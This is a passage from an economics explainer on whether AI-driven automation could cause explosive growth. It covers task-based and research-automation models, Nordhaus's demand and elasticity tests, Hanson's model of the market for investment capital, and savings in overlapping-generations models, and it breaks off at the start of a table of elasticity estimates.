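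To see why, suppose machines already do every task, all tasks are alike, and nothing wears out. Output is then D^η × K, where D is data and K is capital. Data grows by the amount of output, and capital grows by s times output, where s is the saving rate. Capital therefore ends up close to sD, which makes the growth rate of data about sD^η. This rate rises with the level of data, so growth explodes at a definite date, as in the first section's formula with η in place of φ. If output per unit of capital starts at 1 a year and people save 25% of output, the explosion comes after 8 years when η is 0.5 and after 40 years when η is 0.1. Any positive η produces an explosion. These times are counted from when machines do every task, so they can't be used to forecast an explosion in an economy where people still do some tasks.

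The result depends heavily on letting machine productivity rise without limit. Farboodi and colleagues take their formula from machine learning, where a model's error rate falls as a power of the amount of training data. They then treat productivity as the inverse of error, raised to some power, which they acknowledge is a substantial assumption. It is hard to defend when errors become very rare. A driverless taxi that makes a tenth as many mistakes is more valuable, but it doesn't carry ten times as many passengers. Farboodi and colleagues point out that cheaper capital would push the cost of automated tasks towards zero anyway. That helps explain why automation spreads, but it isn't enough to make growth explode at a finite date. If productivity levelled off, a fully automated economy would at best grow at a constant exponential rate.

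### Automated research

Research can set off an explosion without any change in how well machines replace workers in ordinary production. Trammell and Korinek examine an economy with a fixed population, where

Y ∝ A × K^α and g_A ∝ A^(−β) × K^ξ.

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and g_A is the growth rate of general productivity, A. The exponent α is capital's share of income, so production is Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1). The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. If β is 1, doubling A halves the growth from a given amount of research. The exponent ξ (xi) measures how much extra capital speeds up research. If ξ is 0.5, quadrupling capital makes productivity grow twice as fast.

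If capital stays in proportion to output, K is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Substituting this into the research equation gives

g_A ∝ A^(ξ/(1−α) − β).

When ξ/(1−α) is greater than β, the exponent is positive, so better technology makes technology improve faster and output becomes infinite at a finite date. The term 1/(1−α) reflects a second feedback loop inside the first, in which better technology raises output, part of the extra output becomes capital, and that capital raises output again.

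If machines can easily replace researchers, ξ equals λ (lambda), the exponent on research effort in general, and the condition becomes λ/β > 1 − α. With capital's share at one-third, λ/β must exceed 0.67. If capital and labour are gross complements in production, extra capital soon stops helping, output is roughly proportional to A times L, and λ/β must exceed 1. An elasticity below one therefore makes the condition harder to meet, but not impossible.

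Trammell and Korinek collect several estimates of λ/β. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared productivity growth with growth in research effort and found a ratio of about one-third. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue that research drew in less able people as it expanded, and correcting for this raises the ratio to about three-fifths. The corrected figure applies better to machines, because a computer can run many copies of the best available researcher. The ratio is much higher for individual technologies.

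| Where the estimate comes from | λ/β | Explosion with σ = 1 in production (needs 0.67)? | Explosion with σ below 1 (needs 1)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | about 0.33 | No | No |
| Whole economy, adjusted for researchers' ability | about 0.6 | No | No |
| AI software | above 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Semiconductors | about 5 | Yes | Yes |

The estimates for software and semiconductors assume that those industries do not benefit from research done elsewhere. They also cover single industries, and an economy that became very good at making chips would still need food and houses. The whole-economy figures are the better guide to whether all output would explode, and they fail the test. The adjusted figure fails narrowly and would pass if capital's share rose from one-third to just over 40%. Automating part of production would raise that share, α, and automating all of it would raise α to 1,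 at which point any positive ξ would pass the test.

An economy that fails the test could still grow very fast for a while before slowing again. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software matched the human brain in both ability and efficiency, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. That is about the number of human researchers in the world. The total computing power of these chips has been doubling about every ten months, and five more years at that pace would multiply the virtual workforce by 64. With λ/β at one-third, a 64-fold rise in research effort would eventually make productivity four times as high as it would otherwise have been, a gain that would take about 70 years at 2% growth.

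Research may also have speed limits that adding researchers can't remove. If each experiment has to wait for the result of the one before, a million extra researchers make little difference. In some models, profits limit research because an inventor earns money only until a rival finds something better, so faster invention reduces the reward for each invention. Aghion and colleagues give an example in which automating part of research lowers growth. Research has its own bottleneck tasks as well. Jones notes that computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

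### Machines that only make machines

Trammell and Korinek also consider a case, drawn from work by Mookherjee and Ray, in which automation transforms only the production of capital goods. Suppose each machine can build one new machine a year, a quarter of all machines do so, and 5% wear out. The stock of machines then grows by 20% a year without any labour. The remaining machines and all the workers produce consumer goods, with σ equal to one and a capital exponent of one-third. Output of consumer goods grows by a third of 20%, or 6.7% a year, and workers still receive two-thirds of the income from making them. If machines get better at building machines, both growth rates rise without limit. Growth accelerates even though the labour share is constant, a combination that Nordhaus's model rules out.

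This outcome depends on σ being exactly one in the production of consumer goods. If σ were 0.5, machines would still multiply, but output of consumer goods could never exceed 1.5 times its starting level without labour-augmenting progress. Trammell and Korinek therefore treat accelerating growth with a constant labour share as a technical possibility and set it aside.

### A model fitted to American data

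None of these models predicts when growth would speed up. The most detailed attempt is *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), which fits a task model to data on the US private business sector from 1950 to 2023 and on several individual industries.

Official statistics don't record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each task was at different dates. By this measure, the automated share in the private business sector rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, with machines taking over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti calculate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. In the computer industry, the gap was at least 9.5 points. If automation had stopped in 1950 while machines kept improving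 at the tasks they already did, the private business sector would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth.

They set the cross-task elasticity, σ_task, at 0.3. They argue that it should be lower than the measured elasticity between capital and labour, because firms can respond to higher wages both by changing the mix of tasks and by automating new ones, and the measured elasticity reflects both responses.

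At such a low value, even very large productivity gains on some tasks raise output little by themselves. Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinite productivity in half of all the work people do, which accounts for a third of GDP, would raise output by only 18%. This figure holds everything else fixed, including the number of workers on the remaining tasks. If the displaced workers moved to those tasks and were equally good at them, output would rise by about 48%. If the capital stock then grew in proportion to output, output would eventually reach about 2.7 times its starting level. Bottlenecks still limit output a great deal in this example, but much less than the 18% figure suggests.

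The full simulation does let labour and capital move. It also includes research, which uses the same inputs as other production and so benefits from the same automation. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output supports more research. Jones and Tonetti run the simulation at two speeds.

If automation continues as it has in the private business sector, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be at a steady 2%. In the very long run, growth explodes if machines eventually do every task, but falls back to a low rate if a small fraction of tasks always needs people. The two paths look the same for about 75 years.

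If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones showed a somewhat faster version, with growth of 13% by 2040.

Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback in a number, Φ (capital phi). It applies to the case where people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and growth explodes if Φ is above one. In terms of their data it is approximately

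Φ = (0.5% + x/(1−σ_task))/3%,

where 0.5% is the yearly improvement in people's own productivity, x is the share of remaining tasks that machines take over each year, and 3% is the initial growth rate of total output. With x at 1.7% and σ_task at 0.3, Φ is just under one. At the computer industry's 4%, it is about two.

This model also has a dividing line, but at an elasticity well below one. With x at 1.7%, Φ passes one when σ_task reaches about 0.32. In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti set σ_task at 0.5, which gave a Φ of 1.4 and growth that eventually explodes. By March they had lowered σ_task to 0.3, which brought Φ down to 0.95. Growth then levels off in the long run, although at 19% a year. The two drafts still differ little about the coming decades. January's put income in 2060 at 19% above trend, and March's put it at 13% above.

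The automation measure is the weakest part of the evidence. If the true rate were half of what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

### How fast will the remaining tasks fall?

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement over AI and growth to economists' view that bottlenecks are a serious constraint. But part of the disagreement is about how long the bottlenecks will last. Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario assumes that machines will keep taking over the remaining tasks at roughly the historical pace, with a long tail of tasks that are hard to automate. For most of the period they study, engineers designed each machine for a particular job, so progress on one task did little to help automate others. A system that can learn many kinds of work could take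 over many of the remaining tasks at about the same time. The data end in 2017 for most of the industries, 2021 for agriculture and 2023 for the private business sector, which is too early to show much of this even if it has begun.

The table shows how fast the cap on output rises in the simple task model at different rates of automation, starting from 81% automation. The first two rates are those of the private business sector and the computer industry. At the last rate, the economy would reach 99% automation in 17 years.

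| Share of remaining tasks automated each year | Years to reach 99% | Yearly growth of the cap, σ_task = 0.2 | σ_task = 0.3 | σ_task = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 173 | 2.1% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| 4% | 74 | 5.0% | 5.7% | 8.0% |
| 17% | 17 | 21% | 24% | 34% |

Raising σ_task from 0.2 to 0.5 makes the cap set by human labour grow 1.6 times as fast, while automating ten times as quickly makes it grow ten times as fast. The pace of automation therefore matters more over the next few decades than the exact elasticity. Once people are no longer needed for any essential task, this cap disappears at every value of σ_task, leaving limits such as energy and the time it takes to build machines.

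A pace of 17% a year would be ten times the historical average and four times the computer industry's pace. It would also have to include physical work. Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks they expect people to go on doing for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and looking after a confused patient with dementia at night. Jones also points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 race for driverless vehicles organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency. These cars are built for one job, so they are weaker evidence about machines that can learn many. But they show how long the last few difficulties in a task can delay its automation, and in these models the last few tasks determine how high output can go.

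## Why do some analyses leave out supply or demand?

The models so far concentrate on how an economy produces things. Most of them include little about what people want to buy or why people keep saving as they get richer. "Supply and demand" can refer to the market for goods, where producers supply things and consumers choose what to buy, or to the market for investment capital, where savers supply funds and businesses demand them to pay for projects. An analysis can leave out one side of either market, and sometimes this changes the answer.

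### How spending shifts when one good gets cheaper

Besides asking how easily information capital can replace labour, Nordhaus asks whether consumers shift their spending towards goods that are rapidly getting cheaper.

His question about consumers starts from Baumol's cost disease, which William Baumol and William Bowen described in 1965 in a study of the performing arts. Playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes as it did two centuries ago. Factories produce more per worker each year, so wages rise. Concert halls must raise musicians' pay too, or the musicians will leave for other work, so concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods. If people keep going to concerts anyway, concerts take a growing share of spending, and the economy's average productivity growth moves towards that of the slow sector.

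Nordhaus calls the reverse case Baumol's growth euphoria. When the price of a fast-improving good falls, people buy so much more of it that its share of spending rises, and average growth speeds up.

To see which case applies, suppose people buy two goods, information and handicrafts, and the same workers can make either. Output per worker rises at a rate h1 in information and h2 in handicrafts. Competition passes these gains on to buyers, so information gets cheaper relative to handicrafts at the rate h1 − h2. Let σ_c be the elasticity of substitution between the two goods in consumption. The quantity of information that people buy, relative to handicrafts, then rises at σ_c(h1 − h2). Spending is price times quantity, so the ratio of spending on information to spending on handicrafts changes at the rate

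σ_c(h1 − h2) − (h1 − h2) = (σ_c − 1)(h1 − h2).

If σ_c is above one, information takes a growing share of spending. If it is below one, handicrafts do.

In Nordhaus's example, σ_c is 1.25, and productivity rises by 10% a year in information and not at all in handicrafts. The spending ratio therefore rises by 2.5% a year. Computers took about 2.0% of spending in 2000, so their share would reach 2.6% a decade later, which Nordhaus says is almost exactly what happened. Over that decade, their contribution to annual growth rises only from 0.20 percentage points (2% of 10%) to 0.26. If the ratio kept rising by 2.5% a year, computers would take more than 150 years to reach half of all spending.

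With a fixed workforce, total consumption grows at the average of h1 and h2, weighted by the two goods' shares of spending. The next table uses the same productivity figures, but information starts at 20% of spending, so consumption initially grows by 2% a year.

| σ_c | Information's share of spending after 50 years | Consumption growth after 50 years | After 100 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
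| 0.5 | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0% |
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1.25 | 47% | 4.7% | 7.5% | 10% |
| 2 | 97% | 9.7% | 10.0% | 10% |

Growth never exceeds 10%, no matter how easily consumers switch, because an average can't exceed its largest component, so demand alone can't produce a singularity. Substitution in production can, because cheaper computers help firms make more computers, whereas a cheaper film doesn't help anyone make the next one. Elastic demand could lead to unlimited growth only if productivity in the information sector were accelerating for some other reason.

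### A test on American spending

Nordhaus tested for growth euphoria using US data on consumer spending and prices since 1929. The data cover 89 categories, such as owner-occupied housing and food provided on farms. He compared the change in each category's share of spending with the change in its relative price. A positive relationship means that categories lose spending share as they get cheaper, so demand is inelastic. With CES preferences, the coefficient equals 1 − σ_c.

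For 1929 to 2012, the coefficient is 0.44, which implies a σ_c of about 0.56. Pooling the shorter periods within that span gives 0.19, or a σ_c of about 0.81. Both coefficients are statistically significant, though not by much. For 1990 to 2013, the coefficient is −0.17, which implies a σ_c of about 1.17, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a σ_c below one. So the evidence for inelastic demand comes mostly from the earlier decades, before computers and the internet became common household purchases.

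These shifts in spending have slowed consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. A drag of that size from 1929 to 2012 would leave consumption about 8% lower than it would otherwise have been. *Baumol's Diseases* (Nordhaus, 2008), an earlier study of whole industries, also found a drag, with the growing share of stagnant sectors lowering overall US productivity growth in the second half of the twentieth century.

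One weakness of the test on consumer spending is that it assumes price changes are unrelated to what people buy more of as they get richer. Health care, for example, could have gained spending share because richer people want more of it, rather than because they didn't cut back when its price rose. Another weakness is that the test measures an average across categories, but growth euphoria requires only one category that gets cheaper fast and keeps gaining share.

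Nordhaus therefore looked separately at six categories related to information technology. Prices fell in all six between 1990 and 2012, but spending shares rose in only three. Information equipment fits the euphoria story best. Its relative price fell by 21.1% a year while its share of spending rose by 4.7% a year, which would imply an elasticity of about 1.2. Prices for internet services fell by only 5.4% a year while their share rose by 24.7% a year. That would imply an elasticity above 5, but the rise in share more likely reflects people signing up for something that had barely existed in 1990.

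### Why growth models drop consumers' choices

Many growth models contain a single good, which people can either consume or invest. With only one good, there is no mix of spending, so these models don't include σ_c. Economists who only want to know what could cause a singularity have another reason to leave consumers out, because consumers' choices can't cause one.

But consumers' choices can prevent a singularity. Take the economy in the table with σ_c at 0.5, and let productivity in information become infinite. Everyone then moves to handicrafts, because a single worker could make all the information anyone wants. Consumption ends up only 56% above its starting level. In general, if a good takes a share x of spending and σ_c is below one, infinite productivity in making it multiplies consumption by

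1/(1 − x)^(1/(1−σ_c)).

This has the same form as the cap on output in the simple task model, with spending shares in place of automated tasks. The mathematics is the same whether a firm combines tasks into a product or a household combines products into a standard of living. A model with bottleneck tasks therefore already allows for consumers' choices, as long as its cross-task elasticity reflects both how readily people swap products and how firms organise work. A one-good model with σ above one leaves those choices out.

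Like the cap on tasks, this limit disappears if machines can make everything people want, ever more cheaply. Nordhaus's fast and slow sectors differ because he assumes flat productivity in one of them. Whether any such sector would survive depends on technology.

### What is an extra unit of computing worth?

Forecasts based on computing trends often leave out demand instead. Nordhaus reports that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014. This trend alone does not show that the economy will soon grow at a similar pace, because growth also depends on demand. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, Kurzweil was reluctant to turn his predictions into GDP forecasts in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, although he had offered a quantitative theory in a 2001 essay.

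Nordhaus objects that growth in computing must be weighted by its economic value, and that an extra unit is worth less as computing becomes plentiful. Suppose computing takes 2% of spending, its quantity rises 1,000-fold, and the quantity of everything else stays the same. Total consumption then rises as follows.

| Elasticity between computing and other goods | Total consumption (start = 1) |
|---|---|
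| 0.5 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 1.15 |
| 1.25 | 1.34 |
| 2 | 2.6 |
| Infinite | 21 |

A forecaster who values every new unit of computing at today's price gets the result in the last row. That method implicitly assumes that computing is a perfect substitute for everything else people buy. With an elasticity of 1, the same increase in computing is worth a 15% gain, or about seven years of growth at 2%.

Electricity is a familiar example of the same problem. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, notes that generating electricity for almost nothing would have only a minor effect on the economy in the short term, because most of what consumers pay covers delivery. Similarly, he expected businesses to be slow to use cheap computers, because they needed people who understood both computers and the business, and training such people wasn't getting cheaper at the same pace. He later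 made the general point in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that a spectacular improvement in one part of a complex device usually improves the whole device only slightly.

Forecasters who expect much faster growth can reply that computing will take on new uses. A machine that runs as many calculations per second as a human brain is worth little more than any other computer if it can only run spreadsheets, but it could be worth a salary if it can do a person's job. This reply is reasonable, but it shifts the argument from the quantity of computing to what computing can replace, which a chart of falling hardware prices doesn't show.

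### Hanson's market for investment capital

Hanson's 1998 article is mainly about the other market, in which savers supply capital and businesses use it. Technology determines how many worthwhile projects exist, and so sets the demand for capital. People's patience determines how much they will save at each rate of return, and so sets the supply. Its definition of capital includes skills as well as machines, so labour isn't a separate input and σ doesn't appear.

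The model has four equations. (Hanson writes A for the total return on investment. R replaces it below, because A already stands for the productivity of machines.)

- Supply of capital: r = p + ag
- Demand for capital: R = R(s)
- Investors' share of the return: r = iR
- Growth: g + n = sR

Some letters have different meanings here. The fraction of all capital used to make more capital is s, and R is the total yearly return, after depreciation, on the least attractive project that gets funded. Investors receive r, which is a fraction i of R, and the rest goes to other people, such as rivals who copy an invention. Population grows at rate n, and consumption per person grows at rate g.

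The supply equation describes the return savers need for waiting. The discount rate p measures impatience. Hanson sets it at 3% a year, so the weight given to future consumption halves with each 23 years of delay. He justifies this rate on evolutionary grounds, since a child, born about a generation later, shares half of a parent's genes. The number a measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When a is 1, people who expect their consumption to grow one percentage point faster need a return one point higher to keep saving, because they will need the money less later.

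To find the growth rate, substitute the supply equation into the third equation, which gives R = (p + ag)/i. The growth equation then becomes g + n = s(p + ag)/i. Multiplying by i and collecting the terms in g gives

g = (sp − in)/(i − as).

Hanson's figures for 1995 are p = 3%, a = 1, n = 1.4%, i = 50% and s = 34%. The formula gives (1.02% − 0.70%)/0.16, or 2.0% a year, which matches the growth per person in his table. The published article has s(p − n) in the numerator instead, which gives 3.4%. When a is 1, this second result is the growth rate of total consumption, including population growth.

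Growth becomes very fast as s approaches i/a, because the denominator approaches zero. Raising s while keeping the other 1995 figures unchanged gives the following results.

| Fraction of capital making more capital (s) | Total return on the least attractive funded project (R) | Return to investors (r) | Growth per person (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 40% | 16% | 8% | 5% |
| 45% | 32% | 16% | 13% |
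| 48% | 80% | 40% | 37% |
| 49% | 160% | 80% | 77% |

Hanson lists three conditions for a singularity when a is 1. Investment must benefit people other than the investors (i below 1), saving must be close to i, and even the least attractive funded project must have a very high return. The first condition matters because s can't exceed 100%. If i were 1.2, so that investors gained partly at other people's expense, growth per person could never exceed 6.6%, even if all capital went into making more capital. Population must also grow more slowly than p/a, or 3% a year. (The article has this inequality the wrong way round.)

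In Hanson's model, people choose how much to save, so the saving condition is less of a coincidence than his description of it as a matter of careful balance suggests. When returns are very high, impatience hardly matters, so with a at 1, growth is close to the investors' return, iR. Growth is also close to sR, so s must be close to i. Better projects therefore push saving to the required level without anyone aiming for it. The model's main requirement is a supply of very good projects that doesn't run out.

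Hanson argues that a technology won't raise growth much if it only makes some projects extremely profitable. Few people own a long-term right to carry out a project, so rivals race to start first. They begin as soon as the project promises an ordinary return, and the race uses up most of the extra profit. For example, companies that hoped to dominate computer operating systems spent heavily early on because the winner would earn so much later. To raise growth much, a technology has to raise the return on even the least attractive funded project, which requires improving nearly every kind of capital. In 1998 Hanson thought that no technology had yet done this, and he doubted that any single one could do it quickly.

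Hanson did think that many technologies together might. His table shows s/i, the fraction that has to reach 100% when a is 1, rising from 34% in 1825 to 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995. Extending the trend gives a date of about 2150. However, he calculated these saving fractions from growth rates using the model's equations, so they can't serve as evidence for the model. When a is 1, s/i equals (g + n)/(p + g), which reaches 100% only if g is infinite, so extending s/i in a straight line to 100% assumes the singularity it seems to predict.

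In a comment on the article, the philosopher Nick Bostrom also objected that the trend had only three data points, apart from a very rough estimate for 1750. He suggested that people might have saved less in the past because they were more likely to lose their savings to a monarch or die of plague before they could spend them. Hanson accepted that the extrapolation was especially problematic, and said he had included it mainly to show where the economy had been within the model.

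### Could people save too little?

Nordhaus's growth model leaves out the supply side of this market by assuming that people save the same fraction of output whether capital earns 5% a year or 500%. In Hanson's model, saving responds to returns, but mostly while growth is slow. In the table above, s rises by nearly a third as growth goes from 2% to 13%, but by less than a tenth as growth goes from 13% to 77%. A fixed saving rate is therefore a better approximation during an explosion than before one.

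Still, people might respond to soaring returns by saving less. A high return increases the reward for each dollar saved, but it also makes people expect to be rich later, which gives them less reason to save now. If the second effect were strong enough, saving might collapse and stop growth from accelerating.

Trammell and Korinek show that it can't collapse fast enough under standard assumptions. They consider an economy where machines are perfect substitutes for workers, so the return on capital rises in step with the productivity of machines. Investors who plan ahead choose a path of consumption that satisfies Hanson's supply equation, which rearranges to

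g = (r − p)/a.

If the return r rises without limit and a is fixed, planned consumption growth g does too. If r starts at 10% and rises by a tenth each year, doubling about every seven years, and p is 3%, then with a at 2, g is 3.5% at first, 8.5% after seven years and 18.5% after 14. If a is 4, meaning people are much keener to enjoy their future wealth early, these figures are about half as large. Growth then passes 20% in about year 21 instead of year 15, so saving behaviour affects when growth reaches a given rate, but growth still rises without limit.

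The same equation shows how much people would save. Once returns are very high, consumption grows at about r/a, and capital grows at about the saving rate times r, because nearly all income comes from capital. For consumption and capital to grow at the same rate, the saving rate must approach 1/a, provided a is above one. That is 50% if a is 2 and 25% if a is 4, so the 25% saving rate in the earlier examples isn't an extreme assumption.

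Trammell and Korinek identify one exception. Growth stops accelerating if a itself rises fast enough as people get richer. In the formula, growth levels off if a doubles every time r doubles. This would mean that people come to care less and less about having more, which resembles John Maynard Keynes's 1930 prediction that growth would eventually free people from economic worry and leave them wondering how to use their leisure. Nordhaus remarks that nearly a century later people show no sign of having enough goods or leisure. But he is observing economies where consumption doubles every few decades, and people whose income doubled every year might behave differently.

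### When only workers save

Trammell and Korinek assume that people who receive capital income can choose to reinvest it. Overlapping-generations models drop this assumption. In the simplest kind, people work and save when young, then live off their savings in retirement and leave nothing to their heirs. All new capital therefore comes out of wages.

In *Robots*, Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) use such a model to show that better robots can make an economy poorer. As in Trammell and Korinek's economy with a robot-only sector, better robots draw money away from the ordinary machines that workers use, and wages fall. In the *Robots* model, lower wages also reduce saving, so the next generation has less capital of both kinds.

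Suppose young people save 30% of their wages, the exponent on ordinary machines is one-third, and a unit of capital invested in robots produces 2 units of output over a generation. If the robots' output per unit of capital rises to 3, total output at first rises by 7%, because the robots are better and the capital stock hasn't changed yet. But wages fall by 18% and saving falls with them, so a generation later output is 3% below its original level. The only clear winners are the people who were already working when the improvement arrived, because they earned their wages before the fall and then received the higher return on their savings.

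Sachs and colleagues show that a government can prevent this by taxing retirees' income from capital and giving the money to young workers. If the transfer makes up for the fall in wages, saving stays the same and every generation gains. In this model, redistribution raises output because it moves income to the people who save.

Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Robots Are Us*. They describe it as supply reducing demand, since workers replaced by machines may be unable to buy what the machines make. The damage comes through lower wages rather than unsold goods. Most models in this debate assume that all output is sold. Wossnig (2026) states this assumption openly in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, where the economy produces as much as it can and investment absorbs whatever is left after other spending.

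*Automation, Stagnation, and the Implications of a Robot Tax* (Gasteiger and Prettner, 2020) shows most clearly how much the results depend on who is assumed to save. In its model, robots are perfect substitutes for workers, and output is proportional to capital once people invest in both robots and ordinary machines. Such an economy can grow forever if savers can reinvest their income from capital, but it stagnates if all savings come from wages. Investors keep the mix of robots and machines at the point where both earn the same return, which fixes the wage. Savings per worker are therefore fixed, and so is capital per worker.

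Gasteiger and Prettner find that stagnation persists if people work for two periods instead of one, if they leave bequests, and if the elasticity of substitution between robots and workers is 2 instead of infinite. However, the bequest result depends on how productive robots are. In their example, capital produces only about half its own cost over a generation, so no reasonable amount of saving could keep the economy growing. Each generation leaves its heirs 37.5% of its income, including income from inherited capital. At that rate, growth would continue forever if capital returned more than 2.7 times its cost per generation, or about 4% a year over 25 years. Gasteiger and Prettner say that they don't regard stagnation as the likely outcome, and that only evidence on how people accumulate assets can show which kind of model is closer to reality.

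Saving out of wages alone would also change Nordhaus's result. In his model with σ above one and a fixed workforce, total wages eventually grow at 1/σ times the rate of output. If all saving comes from wages, capital ends up growing at that rate too. Output grows at h plus the growth of capital, where h is the rate at which machines improve, so growth settles at

g_Y = hσ/(σ − 1).

There is no singularity, even though σ is above one and machines keep improving. With h at 10%, growth levels off at 50% a year if σ is 1.25, 20% if it is 2 and about 11% if it is 10. A higher elasticity means slower long-run growth here because wages fund the machines, and wages fall further behind output when the elasticity is higher.

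This result no longer holds if the owners of capital reinvest any fixed fraction of their income, even 1%. Each unit of capital earns more every year, so the acceleration eventually returns. Actual owners save much more than 1%. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly off capital save a larger fraction of their income than people who live mainly off wages. Automation would then move income towards the bigger savers and could speed up growth. Wages-only models are more useful as a warning about an economy whose capital belongs mostly to retirees who spend it.

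### What people buy affects who can save

Spending on goods and the supply of saving also affect each other. Sachs and colleagues extend their model to two goods, one that robots can make and one that needs people. Consumers spend a fixed share of their money on each, so σ_c is one. When robots become productive enough to make all of the first good, the second becomes relatively scarce, so its price rises and wages can rise with it. Workers then save more, their savings pay for more robots, and the economy can grow forever even though all saving comes from wages.

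Robots must be very productive for incomes to keep growing in the model with two goods. Each generation's capital stock is a fixed multiple of the previous one's, and the multiple depends on how productive robots are. Suppose spending is split equally between the two goods, workers save 30% of their wages, and the exponent on machines is one-third. The multiple then exceeds one only if a unit of capital invested in robots produces more than about 7.7 units of output per generation, a return of about 8.5% a year over 25 years. Below that level, better robots can leave later generations worse off, as in the model with one good. Above it, everyone's income keeps growing, at a constant rate if robots stop improving and at a rising rate if they keep improving.

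If consumers regarded the two goods as perfect substitutes, this route to growth would disappear, because nobody would pay more for human work. Inelastic demand therefore supports the wages from which workers save, but it also limits how much abundant robot-made goods can raise living standards. Sachs and colleagues say they have no strong intuition about whether new technology will shift spending towards robot-made goods or away from them.

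### When the omissions are harmless

A growth model can safely ignore consumers' choices if machines will be able to make everything people want ever more cheaply, or if people readily give up the goods that machines can't make. Otherwise, a σ above one in one-good production isn't enough for consumption to keep accelerating. Ignoring the value of extra computing is rarely safe, because today's price is a fair guide to what 10% more computing is worth, but not 1,000 times as much.

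A fixed saving rate is a reasonable simplification for predicting whether growth would accelerate, as long as owners of capital keep reinvesting part of their income. It is less reliable for predicting when growth would accelerate, because patience, bequests and taxes affect how fast people can build machines.

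## What elasticity do economists measure?

The growth models take σ as given. Economists have to infer it from what firms did when prices changed.

The best evidence would come from an experiment that raised wages in randomly chosen towns without changing the price of machines. Once firms in those towns had had time to re-equip, economists would measure how many more machines per worker these firms used than firms elsewhere. Nobody has run this experiment, so economists look for events that resemble it.

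### From prices to an elasticity

If firms produce with a CES function and minimise their costs, their choice of capital and labour follows

ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/r) + (σ − 1) ln(A/B),

where w is the wage and r is the yearly cost of using a machine. The second term is the response to prices, which economists want to measure. The third is the response to technology, which nobody observes directly.

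Economists can apply this equation to one country over many years, to differences between countries or industries, or to individual plants. They can also use only the capital half, which relates capital per unit of output to the cost of capital, or only the labour half, which relates output per worker to the wage. In theory both halves give the same σ, but *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collects thousands of published estimates and finds that those from the labour half average about twice those from the capital half.

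Part of the difficulty is that the cost of capital, r, is hard to measure. Most firms own their machines, so economists have no rental payments to record and must construct r from machine prices, interest rates, depreciation and taxes. Random errors in r make firms look less responsive to it than they are, which pushes estimates of σ towards zero.

### One falling labour share, several explanations

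Technology is a more serious problem. Suppose that over 40 years capital per worker rises by 50% and labour's share of income falls from 66.7% to 62%. Each row of the table fits these figures exactly.

| σ | What technology must have done |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | B grew 1.5 percentage points a year faster than A |
| 1.25 | A grew 1.5 percentage points a year faster than B |
| 2 | A and B grew at the same rate |

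Effective labour grew faster than effective capital in the first row and more slowly in the other two, which lowers labour's share in all three. If machines keep improving, Nordhaus's model predicts eventual stagnation for the first economy and a singularity for the other two.

Price data don't help separate σ from the bias of technical change, because quantities and income shares already determine relative prices. Output data aren't enough either, since they restrict only a weighted average of the growth of A and B. In 1978, Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez proved the general result that economists can't infer both σ and the bias from output, inputs and prices without assuming something about the form of technology.

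Economists usually assume that the ratio of A to B either stays constant or follows a steady trend. Nordhaus tried both assumptions on US business data.

| Period | σ with no trend | σ with a trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–2014 | 1.08 | 0.66 |
| 1948–1965 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| 1965–2014 | 1.19 | 0.83 |

Both estimates for the full period differ significantly from one by the usual statistical test, one above it and the other below. The 1.08 estimate has a standard error of only 0.02, but this reflects noise in the data, not uncertainty about technology. When Nordhaus allows for errors that persist from year to year, the estimates become 1.12 and 0.75, and neither is clearly different from one.

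Even if 1.08 were right, the acceleration would be very slow. By the earlier calculation, effective capital per worker would have to double about 40 times before capital's share of income reached 80%, compared with 15 times at σ = 1.25.

Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010), in *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, dispute the view that economists can't estimate σ and the bias together. They generated artificial data with a known σ and tested when standard methods recover it. Estimating the production function jointly with the equations for capital and labour works much better than using a single equation. But the joint method still requires an assumption about the production function and the path of technology, so it doesn't refute the 1978 result. If technology actually changed irregularly, the method could give the wrong answer.

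### The main studies

Several studies try to get closer to the ideal experiment. In 2008 Robert Chirinko surveyed the existing estimates. Chirinko and Mallick (2014) compared American industries in *The Substitution Elasticity, Factor Shares, Long-Run Growth, and the Low-Frequency Panel Model*. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman compared countries, and Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval started from data on individual factories. The most recent estimate comes from *Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary draft by Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026).

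| Study | Evidence | σ |
|---|---|---|
| Chirinko (2008) | Survey of earlier estimates | 0.4 to 0.6 |
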